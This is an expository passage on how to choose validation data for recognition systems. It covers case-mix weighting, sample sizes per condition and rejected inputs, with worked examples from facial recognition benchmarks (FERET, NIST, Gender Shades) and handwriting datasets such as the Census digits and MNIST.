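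Deliberately choosing mostly difficult cases helps developers find weaknesses and distinguish between good systems that would all score 99% on ordinary images. But the results can't be used to estimate how often a system will fail in practice. For comparing programs, Mansfield and Wayman recommend the "Three Bears" rule, which says the set should be neither too hard nor too easy, because the comparison is useless if every system scores close to zero or close to 100%.

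The tester can also report the score in the worst condition. Unlike the average, this score can support a claim that accuracy doesn't fall below a certain level in any of the listed conditions. It suits uses where failure in one condition is unacceptable, however rare that condition is. It doesn't cover conditions outside the list, and it tends to be too low when there are many small groups. If a system is right 90% of the time in each of ten conditions and the tester has 100 cases of each, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 85% on average, purely by chance. Testing the lowest-scoring condition on a fresh sample would show whether it is really worse.

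| Kind of set | System X | System Y | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors the indoor entrance | 98.75% | 97.76% | How often the system will be right there |
| Balanced, one third each | 91.5% | 95% | Performance if every listed condition matters equally |
| Hard, half dim and half angled | 87.5% | 93.5% | Ability on difficult images |
| Worst condition only | 80% | 90% | The lowest accuracy in any listed condition |

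Testers can calculate all four rows from the same set if they know the score and condition of every image. NIST, the American standards agency that tests facial recognition programs, similarly reports separate results for several kinds of photograph.

### Reweighting

If a set has the wrong case mix, the tester can correct the overall score by giving some cases more weight. When a condition makes up a share $q_c$ of the set and $p_c$ of the target population, each case in it gets the weight

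$$w_c = \frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

Suppose the company tested system X on 1,000 images from the indoor entrance and now wants to know how it would do at the yard gate. Angled images are 2% of the set and 30% of the target, so each counts 15 times. Each image in good light counts as one third of an image. The weighted score is 91.85%, the same as in the table.

Sperrin and colleagues recommend this weighting when the validation data come from a different hospital than the one where the model would be used. They call the difference a "validation gap", and point out that large weights show which patients are under-represented, and so where the model may do badly without anyone noticing. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) applies the same idea to positive and negative cases. A tester with no data from the target population can use an estimate of how common positive cases are in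 it. The method can also give more weight to the more serious kind of error, such as a missed cancer.

Reweighting makes the score less precise. In the weighted score for the yard gate, 20 angled images carry 30% of the weight, so chance results on a few of them could change the score a lot. Its margin of error is about 5.6 points either way. If the company collected 1,000 images at the yard gate itself, the margin would be about 1.6 points.

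Weighting the results by condition also assumes that the system does equally well in a given condition wherever it occurs. "Dim light" may mean a broken lamp at the indoor entrance but rain before sunrise in the yard. Weights can't correct for that difference, because both count as the same condition.

Reweighting can't make up for a condition that nobody sampled. If the set contained no angled images, $q_c$ would be zero and there would be no results to reweight. The good-light and dim-light images would account for 67.85 points of system X's score at the yard gate. The missing 30% of cases could add between zero and 30 points, so the overall score could be from about 68% to 98%. Only some angled images, or an assumption about how X handles them, can narrow that range.

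### How many cases each condition needs

The $3/n$ limit from document review applies to each condition separately. If a system makes no errors on 300 independent cases of one condition, its error rate for that condition could still be about 1%. A random sample of 1,000 images from the indoor entrance would contain about 20 angled ones. If the system got all 20 right, its error rate on angled images could still be as high as 14%. To get 300 angled images by random sampling, the company would have to collect about 15,000 images.

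Setting a quota is much cheaper. The company could collect 300 images in each of the three conditions, then weight each condition by its true share when calculating the overall score. For system X at the indoor entrance, the margin of error on the overall score would be about 0.75 points, compared with 0.7 for the random sample of 1,000. The margin for angled images would fall from about 18 points to less than 5.

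Without a quota for each group, test sets often contain only a few cases from some groups. *When Oracle Conditioning Misleads Deployment* (2026), a study of programs that outline the heart on ultrasound scans, used a test set of 50 patients, five of whom had poor-quality images. The study warns against drawing conclusions from those five. A program that got all five right could still fail on 45% of such scans.

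Mansfield and Wayman also describe a "Rule of 30" for systems that do make errors. To be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one, a tester needs at least 30 errors. System X is wrong on 20% of angled images, so 150 of them should be enough. In good light it is wrong on only 0.5%, so the tester would need about 6,000 images. Measuring a very low error rate precisely takes many images, which matters if the company wants to claim that one system makes half as many errors as another.

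Both rules assume that the cases are independent, and ten images of one employee are not. If the system has trouble with his beard, it will probably have trouble in all ten. With $n$ people, $k$ images of each and a correlation $\rho$ between the results for two images of the same person, the images are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 100 people with ten images each and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 270. A thousand images of a single person would be excellent evidence about that person and almost none about the other employees.

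Testers can still take more than one image of each person. ISO/IEC note that taking another image of someone who is already there costs much less than recruiting someone new. For the same money, testers often get a more precise result from several images each of fewer people than from one image each of slightly more people. Mansfield and Wayman advise averaging over people instead of attempts, because otherwise someone who needs eight attempts to be recognized counts eight times as much as someone who needs one.

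As with the studio portraits, more images from the wrong place don't help. The railway company would learn more about its yard gate from 500 images taken there than from 50,000 taken indoors.

### Inputs that the system rejects

Many systems refuse to answer when an image is too blurred or a result too uncertain. Suppose a system receives 1,000 images, rejects 200 and is right about 784 of the other 800. Its accuracy on accepted images is 784 out of 800, or 98%. Its share of correct answers among all images is 784 out of 1,000, or 78.4%. The two are linked by

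$$\text{share correct overall} = \text{share accepted} \times \text{accuracy on accepted cases},$$

which here is $0.80 \times 0.98 = 0.784$.

The 98% is the fair figure for someone who already has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, from 2024, gives the example of a patient whose result the system has accepted. For that patient, the chance of a "silent" failure, one that nobody notices, is 2%. The 98% is also fair when rejected cases go to somebody who can deal with them, such as a guard who checks staff cards, as long as the tester also reports the 20% rejection rate, which the company needs to decide how many guards to employ.

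The 78.4% is the fair figure when a rejection leaves the job undone. For example, if the company wants to count employees who pass a camera in the yard, each rejected image is a missed person, because nobody will stop the employee for a second photograph. The same figure is right for a claim that the system can replace the guard altogether.

If the door allows three tries, the tester has to let people make all three and count how many get through. If each try had an independent 20% chance of rejection, only 0.8% of employees would fail all three, but a person whose glasses reflect the lamp will probably have the same problem each time. Mansfield and Wayman distinguish the error rate for single comparisons, which leaves out failures to capture a usable image, from the error rate for the whole transaction, which includes them. If a seller quotes only the first rate, a door that often stays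 shut because it can't capture a usable image may look very accurate.

A system can also improve its accuracy on accepted cases by rejecting more cases. At the yard gate, system X would receive 300 angled images in every 1,000. If it rejected 200 of these and still got 80% of the remaining 100 angled images right, its accuracy on accepted images would rise from 91.85% to 94.8%, but the share of all employees it recognised would fall to about 76%. Two systems' accuracy on accepted cases is therefore comparable only if they accept about the same share of the same images.

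The tester can cause the same distortion by removing bad images before the test. ISO/IEC forbid this unless the tester has written down the criteria in advance, and require the tester to report how many images were excluded. For example, the tester may set a rule to exclude fingerprints smaller than 0.25 square centimetres, but may not exclude whatever looks unusable.

Medical researchers face the same choice with inconclusive tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* advises against leaving such patients out, because the remaining ones may be mostly clear cases at either extreme. It recommends a cautious rule, "intention to diagnose", which counts an inconclusive result as a missed disease if the patient is ill and as a false alarm if the patient is healthy. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* followed this rule when it tested ChatGPT on 300 pelvic masses, 155 of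 them malignant. It also reported results without the inconclusive answers, to show how much difference they made.

The cautious rule can be too harsh, because a doctor who gets an inconclusive scan usually orders another test rather than sending the patient home. The reason for the missing answer also matters. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, separates scans that nobody can interpret, often because of poor image quality, from results that lie between clearly positive and clearly negative, and from results that nobody recorded. A new scan may fix a blurred image, but a borderline result may stay borderline however often the doctor repeats the test.

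### Conditions that nobody listed

The procedure depends on a list of conditions, and critics can object that no such list is complete. ISO/IEC describe an example from KING, a collection of speech recordings. About halfway through recording, staff had to take the equipment apart, and they later reassembled it according to the original wiring diagram. The new recordings had slightly different frequency characteristics, which complicated every later comparison, but nobody would have put the reassembly on a list of conditions.

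Even the conditions people can think of soon produce too many combinations to cover. Six factors with four levels each make 4,096 combinations, and at 300 cases each, the set would need more than 1.2 million cases.

Random sampling from actual use partly solves this problem. If the company samples images from the yard gate over a whole year, the sample will include fog, hoods and dirty lenses about as often as they naturally occur, whether or not anybody thought of them. The overall score will then account for these conditions correctly, but it won't show the effect of each one. This method only works once there is a camera at the gate, and it will miss conditions that are very rare or haven't occurred yet.

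Testers can also look for unfamiliar cases without naming what makes them unfamiliar. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to compress and then reconstruct the records of the patients used to develop a model. The network reconstructs unusual patients' records badly, so its error measures how much a patient differs from the original ones. They applied this method to models that predict death after a heart valve is replaced through a catheter, using Dutch patient records. An acceptable overall score sometimes hid serious weaknesses in particular groups, and some models that scored poorly overall still worked as well for certain groups as they had during development. The method can find only differences in the recorded data, so it would miss a new surgical technique that nobody had entered.

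*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that neither the size of a dataset nor its demographic balance is enough to show that it is representative. It may be possible to make a reasonable estimate of the inputs that a system with a narrow, fixed job will receive. For an open-ended chatbot, it may be impossible to justify such an estimate, because users can ask anything and their next question depends on the last answer. The paper recommends testing such a system in specified scenarios and limiting the claim to stated tasks, populations, languages and versions of the model. Narrowing the claim in this way is also the last of Freiesleben and Zezulka's four steps.

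For the depot, a narrower claim might be that the system recognises employees who face the camera when a light meter at the door shows at least a certain brightness. This is a good reply to the objection, since the company no longer claims anything about fog or darkness, but it doesn't help an employee who arrives in fog. The narrower claim still has unlisted conditions, such as a new style of safety goggles, though there should be fewer.

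A seller can also abuse narrowing a claim, by testing a system in twenty conditions and then claiming success only in the twelve where it did best. Some of those twelve scores will be high by luck, so the seller should test the narrower claim on new cases. The company then has to keep the system within the limits of the claim, for instance by having the door switch to staff cards whenever the light meter reads below the stated level.

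## Facial recognition: choosing light, angle, camera and database

Someone testing facial recognition has to choose the light, angle and camera, as well as the database of known faces that the program compares new photographs with. The size and make-up of that database can change the number of errors as much as the lighting can.

### From two photographs to a match

A facial recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and two photographs match if they score at or above it. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people reach the threshold, and a false non-match when two photographs of the same person fall below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so either error rate is hard to interpret without the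 other at the same threshold.

Different programs score on different scales. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, Grother (2026) gives several programs' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken in different years. A 2024 program from IDEMIA gave the pair 6,804, and a 2025 program from Paravision gave it 0.41. Both are strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high on either program. A 2014 program from Cogent gave the pair 2,521, a score that nearly half of all pairs of different people would reach.

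A tester therefore has to run the program on many pairs of different people to learn how often a threshold produces false matches. By the $3/n$ rule, the tester needs about three million pairs without an error to claim a rate of at most one false match in a million. Just 2,450 people can form three million pairs, but each person then appears in 2,449 of them. The pairs are far from independent, so the tester should recruit more people. The threshold is also a setting, so the tester should choose it on the tuning set.

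### Why the size of the gallery belongs to the test

If employees at the railway depot tap a staff card before they look at the camera, the program compares the new photograph (the probe) only with the stored photograph for that card. This is called verification, or one-to-one comparison. Without cards, the program has to compare the probe with all 600 staff photographs (the gallery). This one-to-many search gives a stranger 600 chances of resembling somebody.

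If each comparison has a false match rate $p$ and the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search for someone outside a gallery of $N$ people produces at least one false match is

$$1 - (1-p)^N .$$

With a false match rate of one in a million, this gives:

| People in the gallery | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.000001 |
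| 600 | 0.06% | 0.0006 |
| 48,000 | 4.7% | 0.048 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 12,000,000 | over 99.99% | 12 |

The same program at the same threshold is very safe at the depot but useless without human help for picking strangers out of a national database. To keep the chance of a false match at 1% with a million people enrolled, the operator would need a false match rate of about one in 100 million. That requires a higher threshold, which makes the program miss more people who are in the gallery. A tester who measures misses with 600 people enrolled therefore can't assume the same miss rate for a larger gallery.

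Real comparisons aren't independent, and some people resemble others more than average. Suppose half of all strangers never cause a false match and the other half cause them at twice the average rate. With a million people enrolled, 43% of searches would then produce a false match instead of 63%, but for the second half the figure would be 86%. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* also notes that some search programs don't simply compare the probe with every stored photograph in turn. The formula doesn't apply to those programs, so the tester has to run real searches.

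Relatives are a particular problem. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of NIST slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, describes a test in which ten programs searched for Ngan's sister among 12 million mugshots and one photograph of Ngan. All ten returned Ngan as the most similar person, though with weak scores. If a tester saved time by drawing a random gallery of 48,000 from those 12 million, a person's sister would have only a 0.4% chance of being in it, so the test would almost always leave out a comparison that the real system makes in every search.

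### How researchers chose their faces

In the early 1990s most papers on facial recognition reported accuracy above 95%, usually on fewer than 50 people, and few of them used the same photographs. The American government's FERET (Face Recognition Technology) programme tried to fix this with a shared collection. *The FERET database and evaluation procedure for face-recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Wechsler and colleagues, 1998) describes how photographers took the pictures in 11 sessions between August 1993 and December 1994, at a university and at army laboratories. They used the same equipment but had to reassemble it for each session, so the light, scale and background varied. Each person sat for 5 to 11 pictures, some from the front and some from the side. Some people came back on another date, a few of them nearly a year later.

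The dates matter because two photographs from one sitting show the same haircut, lighting and clothes. A program could match the clothes instead of the faces. The clothes would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the test data but not in use. The FERET team checked for this by reversing the colour of people's clothes in some of the images. After a first test with 317 people in the gallery, they decided they needed larger galleries and many more pairs of photographs from different dates. By March 1995 they had 8,525 images of 884 people.

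FERET's designers also chose the test's difficulty so that it would be neither too easy nor too hard for the programs of the day. As with any set chosen for its difficulty, a program's percentage score on FERET doesn't estimate its accuracy at a real door or border.

Phillips and colleagues distinguish tests in which everyone is in the gallery from tests in which some people are not. In the first kind, which is easier, one program from MIT ranked the right person first for 80% of the probes and among the top ten for 87%. Such a test can't measure false alarms because it includes no strangers, so the depot's validation set has to include people who don't work there.

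*Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) tested ten companies' products on 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people from the State Department's archive of Mexican visa applications. The largest earlier test had covered 1,196 people. With this many people, the researchers could measure how accuracy changed with the size of the gallery and with the months between two photographs. Men were easier to recognise than women, and older people were easier than younger ones.

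The 2002 test also included a smaller collection with outdoor photographs. According to the published summary of the test, the best systems verified about 90% of people under reasonably controlled indoor light, with a false match rate of 1%. Outdoors, they verified about 50%. A buyer could not have predicted this drop from the visa results alone.

The people in all these photographs posed for the camera. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, wanted photographs that had not been taken for facial recognition. They argued that researchers in a laboratory can vary sunglasses, beards and backgrounds but have no good way to decide how many people should wear sunglasses. They therefore collected 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people from news articles on the web and let the articles determine the mix, which is what they meant by "natural" variation. They admitted that no single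 mix is natural for every use.

News photographers usually photograph politicians, athletes and entertainers, and they choose pictures in which readers can see the face. Huang and colleagues note that few of the photographs show very dim or extreme light. They also used a face detector that mostly found faces turned towards the camera, so the collection tests programs only on faces that the detector found. The makers later warned on the collection's website that it contains very few children, no babies, few people over 80 and relatively few women, and that many ethnic groups barely appear or are missing. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, quotes an estimate that 77.5% of the faces are male and 83.5% are white.

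The standard test on Labeled Faces in the Wild is also too small to show that a program is accurate enough for the depot door. Of its 6,000 pairs of photographs, 3,000 show two different people. A program that gets all 3,000 right could still have a false match rate of about one in 1,000. At that rate, with 600 staff photographs to search, the program would let a stranger into the depot up to 45% of the time.

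### People who appear in both training and test photographs

Huang and colleagues let nobody appear in both the training pairs and the test pairs of their collection. Otherwise a program could learn what a particular politician looks like and recognise him in the test, which would be a poor measure of how well it handles strangers. But developers soon began to train on much larger collections of celebrity photographs from the web, which could include people in the test pairs because many people in the news are celebrities.

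In *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (2024), Wu, Tian and colleagues found many of the same people, and some of the same images, in both a popular training collection called MS1MV2 and the test set Labeled Faces in the Wild and its harder variants. To measure the effect, they trained programs on subsets of equal size, some containing people from the test and some not. The overlap raised the measured accuracy, especially on the harder test sets, probably because good programs already score close to 100% on the original Labeled Faces in the Wild.

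Removing duplicate photographs is not enough to prevent this. A different photograph of the same person can also help, so the tester has to remove every photograph of that person. NIST keeps its test photographs secret, so developers can't train on them, but some of the same people may still appear in other pictures a company has collected.

If the seller trained the program on photographs of the depot's current staff, a good score on those employees may be a fair guide to how well it will recognise them next month. But it is a poor guide to how well the program will recognise new recruits, so the tester should score recruits separately.

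### The photographs in NIST's current tests

NIST now runs continuing tests, and companies from any country can submit programs. The tests use several kinds of photograph, including the visa, border and kiosk images described in NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*. Neurotechnology, one of the companies tested, says nobody supervises people at the kiosks.

| Photograph | Camera and setting | Typical comparison |
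|---|---|---|
| Visa | High-quality portrait like those in visa applications | Border photographs |
| Border | Webcam at an airport immigration desk, medium quality | Visa portraits or earlier border photographs |
| Kiosk | Unsupervised machine, with more very poor images | Border photographs |
| Mugshot | Police portrait from the front | Other mugshots, some at least 12 years older |
| Profile | Police photograph from the side | Mugshots from the front |
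| Webcam | Webcam at the southern US border | Mugshots |

Facial recognition has become much more accurate on good photographs. Grother, Ngan and Watson track the programs of Rank One Computing, a leading American company now called ROC. In verification with a false match rate of one in a million, its 2017 program failed to match 28% of genuine pairs and its 2023 program fewer than 0.2%. In searches of 1.6 million people with false alarms held at 1%, its miss rate fell from 31% in 2018 to below 0.3% in 2023. A buyer who installs an old version gets the old error rate, so an accuracy claim should also give the version number.

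The newest results also depend on the type of photograph. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, from March 2026, reports that ROC's latest program ranked in the top ten at matching old mugshots, visa photographs with border photographs, and border photographs with kiosk photographs, but 14th when the head was turned by at least 45 degrees. A program from another company, Iris ID, ranked 112th out of more than 350 on pairs of border photographs, yet failed to match only 1.08% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million.

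Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that no program led in all of NIST's search tests of February 2023. IDEMIA did best on a set of 12 million mugshots, getting 99.88% correct. CloudWalk led on faces in profile, on matching visa photographs to border photographs, and on kiosk photographs. SenseTime led on webcam photographs, and NEC on mugshots taken at least 12 years apart. A police force and an airport that each picked the best program for its own kind of photograph would have bought different products.

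Sellers often announce results without the figures needed to make that choice. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says that its latest program came first in most of NIST's search tests and made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 version. A 40% reduction could be a fall from 5% to 3% or from 0.5% to 0.3%. An airport with 100,000 passengers a day would fail to recognize 3,000 of them at the 3% rate and 300 at the 0.3% rate.

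Mugshots may have become too easy a test to distinguish between the best programs. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), a talk by a speaker from ROC, compared the ten best programs from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. Accuracy on mugshots had hardly changed, but errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by a factor of about 1.5. Some of the remaining mugshot errors may be mistakes in the answer key, because police sometimes record one person under two identities, and a correct match between the two photographs is then scored as an error.

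Mistakes in the validation set can also change a conclusion. NIST (2021) removed images that did not belong in its mugshot tests, including side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the suspect. Every program's miss rate fell. NIST had been comparing a gallery of each person's most recent photograph with a gallery of all their photographs. The gallery with all the photographs gave better results before the clean-up, but the one with only recent photographs did better afterwards. In August 2025 NIST closed its tests for several weeks, partly to bring in new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025). Anyone comparing scores across a change like this has to check that the programs were tested on the same images.

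### Angle, resolution and distance

Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of conditions within which facial recognition can be expected to work. These conditions include the angle of the head, light, blur, resolution and anything that covers the face. For a good portrait, the head should turn no more than about five degrees to either side, but modern programs can cope with far more. When Grother added his own 2004 portrait to 12 million others, the programs he tried in 2026 could find him from a picture taken fully from the side. The result is impressive, but it comes from only one face, and he also shows a few photographs on which most of the programs failed.

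A poor photograph can make a program match strangers as well as miss people it should recognize. Grother reports that both kinds of error increase as the head turns away from the camera, and he shows an example in which a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels scored high against somebody else's photograph. The validation set needs equally bad pictures of enrolled employees and strangers, because a tester who collects angled and blurred pictures only of employees will measure the misses and overlook the false matches.

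Moving people are harder to photograph well. In *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) ran programs from 2024 on the video from NIST's 2015 test. The table gives the lowest miss rate any program achieved in each setting.

| Setting | People filmed | Gallery | False matches allowed | Best in 2015 | Best in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 250 | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
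| Luggage area | 375 | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 50 | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 50 | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 80 | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| News video | 500 | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

Accuracy improved everywhere, but these figures make it hard to tell which place is most difficult. The arena's gallery was a hundredth of the size of the concourse's and NIST allowed twenty times as many false matches there, so the arena might not seem easier if both tests used the same gallery and limit. News video has the worst result despite a small gallery and a generous limit on false matches. The people in it often look away from the camera, and the stored photographs are also uncontrolled. At a boarding gate, passengers walk straight towards the camera and the airline has a good portrait of each one.

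The same researchers tested cameras at long range, with cooperative people and long lenses. They set the threshold so that 1% of searches of a gallery of 48,000 gave a false alarm. Recognition was possible at 300 metres even when warm air distorted the picture, but it was much worse at 650 metres and beyond. The programs differed widely, so a buyer with a long-range camera can't rely on their average performance.

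### How the people in the set change the score

In *Gender Shades*, the best-known study of who is in a face dataset, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. People often cite the study as evidence about identification, but these programs don't identify whose face it is. Buolamwini and Gebru found that two existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other), so they built a more balanced set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

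The three programs were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall. They misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The study is strong evidence for scoring each group separately, but it didn't measure how often a program mistakes one woman for another.

NIST's 2019 demographic study measured how error rates differ between groups by running 189 programs on more than 18 million photographs of over eight million people. False match rates often differed by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. With most programs, false matches were most common among people from Africa and East Asia and least common among people from Eastern Europe. Several programs from Chinese developers had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs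 explain at least part of the gap.

The two kinds of error have different causes. According to NIST, false non-matches depend strongly on the quality of the photograph. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and if nobody adjusts it for very tall or short people, it photographs them from an awkward angle. Better lighting and a movable camera can help. False match rates vary between groups even when every photograph is excellent, so perfect lighting at the depot might not fix that problem.

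More recent figures show the same pattern. For one competitive American program, Grother, Ngan and Watson give false non-match rates between 0.16% and 0.54%, depending on country of birth. The highest rate is more than three times the lowest, but all are small. Grother's 2026 talk gives false match rates for a program from Innovatrics, at a threshold meant to allow three false matches in 100,000 comparisons. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35, the rate is about one in 24,000 when both were born in Poland and about one in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana.

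Suppose 1,000 young men are enrolled, all from one of these countries, and a stranger of the same age and from the same country approaches the camera. If comparisons are independent, the formula for searches gives a 4% chance of a false match if the men are Polish and 48% if they are Ghanaian. The program and threshold are the same in both cases, so the gallery's make-up is as much a part of the test as its size.

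The way a tester pairs people also affects the measured false match rate. On Grother's figures, the program would falsely match a Polish man with a Ghanaian man at most about once in a million comparisons. If a tester pairs strangers at random from a very mixed set, many pairs will be this easy and the average false match rate will look low. NIST avoids this in its demographic comparison by pairing people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. This is also more like the case of an impostor who borrows a staff card, since he would probably choose one from a man who looks roughly like him.

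The differences can be even larger in searches. Grother reports results at a threshold that should produce a false alarm in one search out of 500. The rate reached one in 16 for East Asian women and was about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men. These rates are not typical of every program, but they show how the overall rate can meet the operator's target while one group of travellers is stopped far more often than others.

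Age strongly affects the miss rate. NIST searched for people in a gallery of 1.6 million, using photographs taken at least ten years after the stored ones, with equal numbers for each sex and age group. A 2024 program from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who were young teenagers in their gallery photographs. It did best on people aged 30 to 60. This is a minor concern for a depot that keeps staff photographs for five years, but a serious one for a country that issues ten-year passports to 13-year-olds.

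### Whether benchmark scores predict results on the street

Critics of these tests argue that a program's score on government portraits is a poor guide to how it will perform on images from a street camera. In 2020, William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies pointed out that one leading program's error rate in NIST's tests rose from 0.1% on good mugshots to 9.3% on photographs taken in everyday settings. Programs have improved much since then, but even in 2024 the best of them missed 20% of the people in news video.

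Critics also point out, and Grother, Ngan and Watson agree, that tests on stored images don't measure how often a camera fails to capture a face or what a human operator does with the result. Operators matter most in police investigations, where a program may return a list of the eight most similar people however low their scores are. If the person in the picture isn't in the database, all eight are wrong, which Grother describes as a false alarm rate of 100%. The officer then has to reject all eight to avoid a false match, and a score for the program alone can't predict how often officers do so.

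In reply, Grother, Ngan and Watson call it a misconception that all of NIST's images are of high quality, and show dim, badly framed webcam pictures from the southern border as counterexamples. The video tests include concourses and public spaces as well as boarding gates. Defenders of benchmarks can also point out that results improved greatly on video as well as on portraits. The best miss rate for video in a public space fell from 26% to 1%, which suggests that portrait scores have some connection to performance on difficult images.

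The best argument for large benchmarks is statistical. Street trials usually involve at most a few hundred volunteers, far too few to measure a false match rate of one in a million. They also can't easily establish who everyone else in the crowd is, so if the camera fails to recognise a wanted man nobody knew was there, the miss isn't counted. NIST can run millions of comparisons between photos of people whose identities are on record, and repeat them exactly for every company.

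The two sides are partly answering different questions, and the evidence supports a fairly narrow use of the scores. A program that does badly on border webcams will almost certainly do badly on a street, so a buyer can use NIST's results to draw up a shortlist. As with ImageNet, the error rate itself doesn't transfer. The public-space video showed 80 people and the programs searched a gallery of 4,800, while a city camera may film 80 people in a minute and compare them with a different list, in rain, at another angle. To find the error rate there, somebody has to test the shortlisted programs with the city's list on pictures from its camera, including pictures of strangers who resemble people on the list.

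## Handwriting: choosing writers, documents and legibility

Handwriting analysis can mean reading what somebody wrote or judging who wrote it. A post office has to read the address on an envelope, whoever wrote it. In a dispute over a handwritten will, the court already knows what the document says and wants to know whether the deceased wrote it.

A validation set for a system that reads handwriting needs pages from many writers, because the system has to recognise the same word in different hands, but one page from each writer may be enough. A set for a system that identifies the writer needs several pages from each person, written on different days. It also needs pages by people whose handwriting happens to be similar, and perhaps by people trying to imitate someone else's.

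### Census employees and high-school students

Shared test sets for handwriting date from about 1959, when Bill Highleyman of Bell Telephone Laboratories was working on programs to recognise handwritten characters. Nagy (2010), in *Document Systems Analysis*, opens a short history of document test data with a conference paper that Highleyman co-wrote that year. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that Highleyman outlined many principles of modern benchmark testing in his PhD thesis and sent his data by post to other researchers, who could then try their own programs on the same characters.

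MNIST, the most famous collection of handwriting, grew out of the American census. In the late 1980s the Census Bureau asked NIST to help find out whether machines could read handwritten forms. NIST sent a sample form to the bureau's 3,400 permanent field workers, and 2,100 completed and returned it. Developers received these characters for training. The test characters came from 500 high-school students, who filled in the forms during maths and science classes.

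Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992), in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*, report how well systems from 26 organisations read the students' characters. About half of the systems read more than 95% of the digits correctly. The best system misread 1.56% of them, about the same as a person (about 1.5%). But many participants complained that the students' characters seemed different from the training characters and harder to read.

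In *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases*, Grother (1993) measured how different the groups were, using the digits of 500 writers from each. He trained the same simple program on the digits of 450 writers at a time and tested it on digits from other writers.

| | Error on Census employees | Error on students |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Census employees | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Trained on students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

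A developer who had only the employees' digits would have reported an error rate of 1.7%, a quarter of the program's rate on the students' digits. Training the program on students' digits removes three points of the 5.1-point gap, so more than half of the gap came from unfamiliar handwriting. The other 2.1 points suggest that the students' digits were inherently harder to recognize. Grother notes that the students crossed their sevens in the European way much more often. Handwriting may not explain the whole gap, though, because NIST also used different methods to cut the digits out of the two groups' forms.

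Neither column gives the error rate the Census Bureau needed, because most people who fill in census forms are neither Bureau employees nor teenage maths students. The employees who returned the form may also have written more neatly than the 1,300 who didn't. Wilkinson and colleagues' only recommendation to potential buyers was to test any system thoroughly on data from the buyer's own application.

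### How MNIST mixed the two groups

Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges wanted training and test digits that resembled each other, so that a bad score would reflect a bad program instead of a change of writers. According to *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), they put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, then added Census employees' digits until each set had 60,000. They kept each writer's digits in only one set, shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in a slightly larger image.

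This makes MNIST convenient for comparing learning methods. But its error rate applies to an even mix of students and Census employees, a population that exists nowhere else. Mixing the groups also hid how badly a program can do on a group it hasn't trained on, which the original sets had exposed.

MNIST's makers released only 10,000 of the 60,000 test digits, possibly because the computers of the time were slow. About half came from students and the rest from only 48 Census employees, whose digits are so clean that they add little to the total error. Thousands of researchers used the same 10,000 digits for 25 years, and the best programs now misread only about 13 of them.

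Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the 50,000 unreleased digits by working out how the makers had processed the original images. Nobody had been able to tune a program to these digits, so they could be used to test how much the long reuse of the public set had inflated scores. Every type of program Yadav and Bottou tried did slightly worse on the reconstructed digits than on the public ones. The error rate of an early neural network, LeNet-5, rose from 0.82% to 1.08%, and that of the best program rose from 0.24% to 0.32%. The ranking of the programs hardly changed, as Recht and colleagues had found with ImageNet.

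Some of the extra errors may not come from reuse. Nearly all of the Census digits among the lost 50,000 were written by employees other than the 48 in the public set, and those employees may have written less neatly. Either way, the rise is small. LeNet-5's error rate grew by about a third on the lost digits, while Grother's program made four times as many errors when it was given students' writing instead of employees'. Yadav and Bottou conclude that a change in the kind of data is far more dangerous than overusing a suitable test set.

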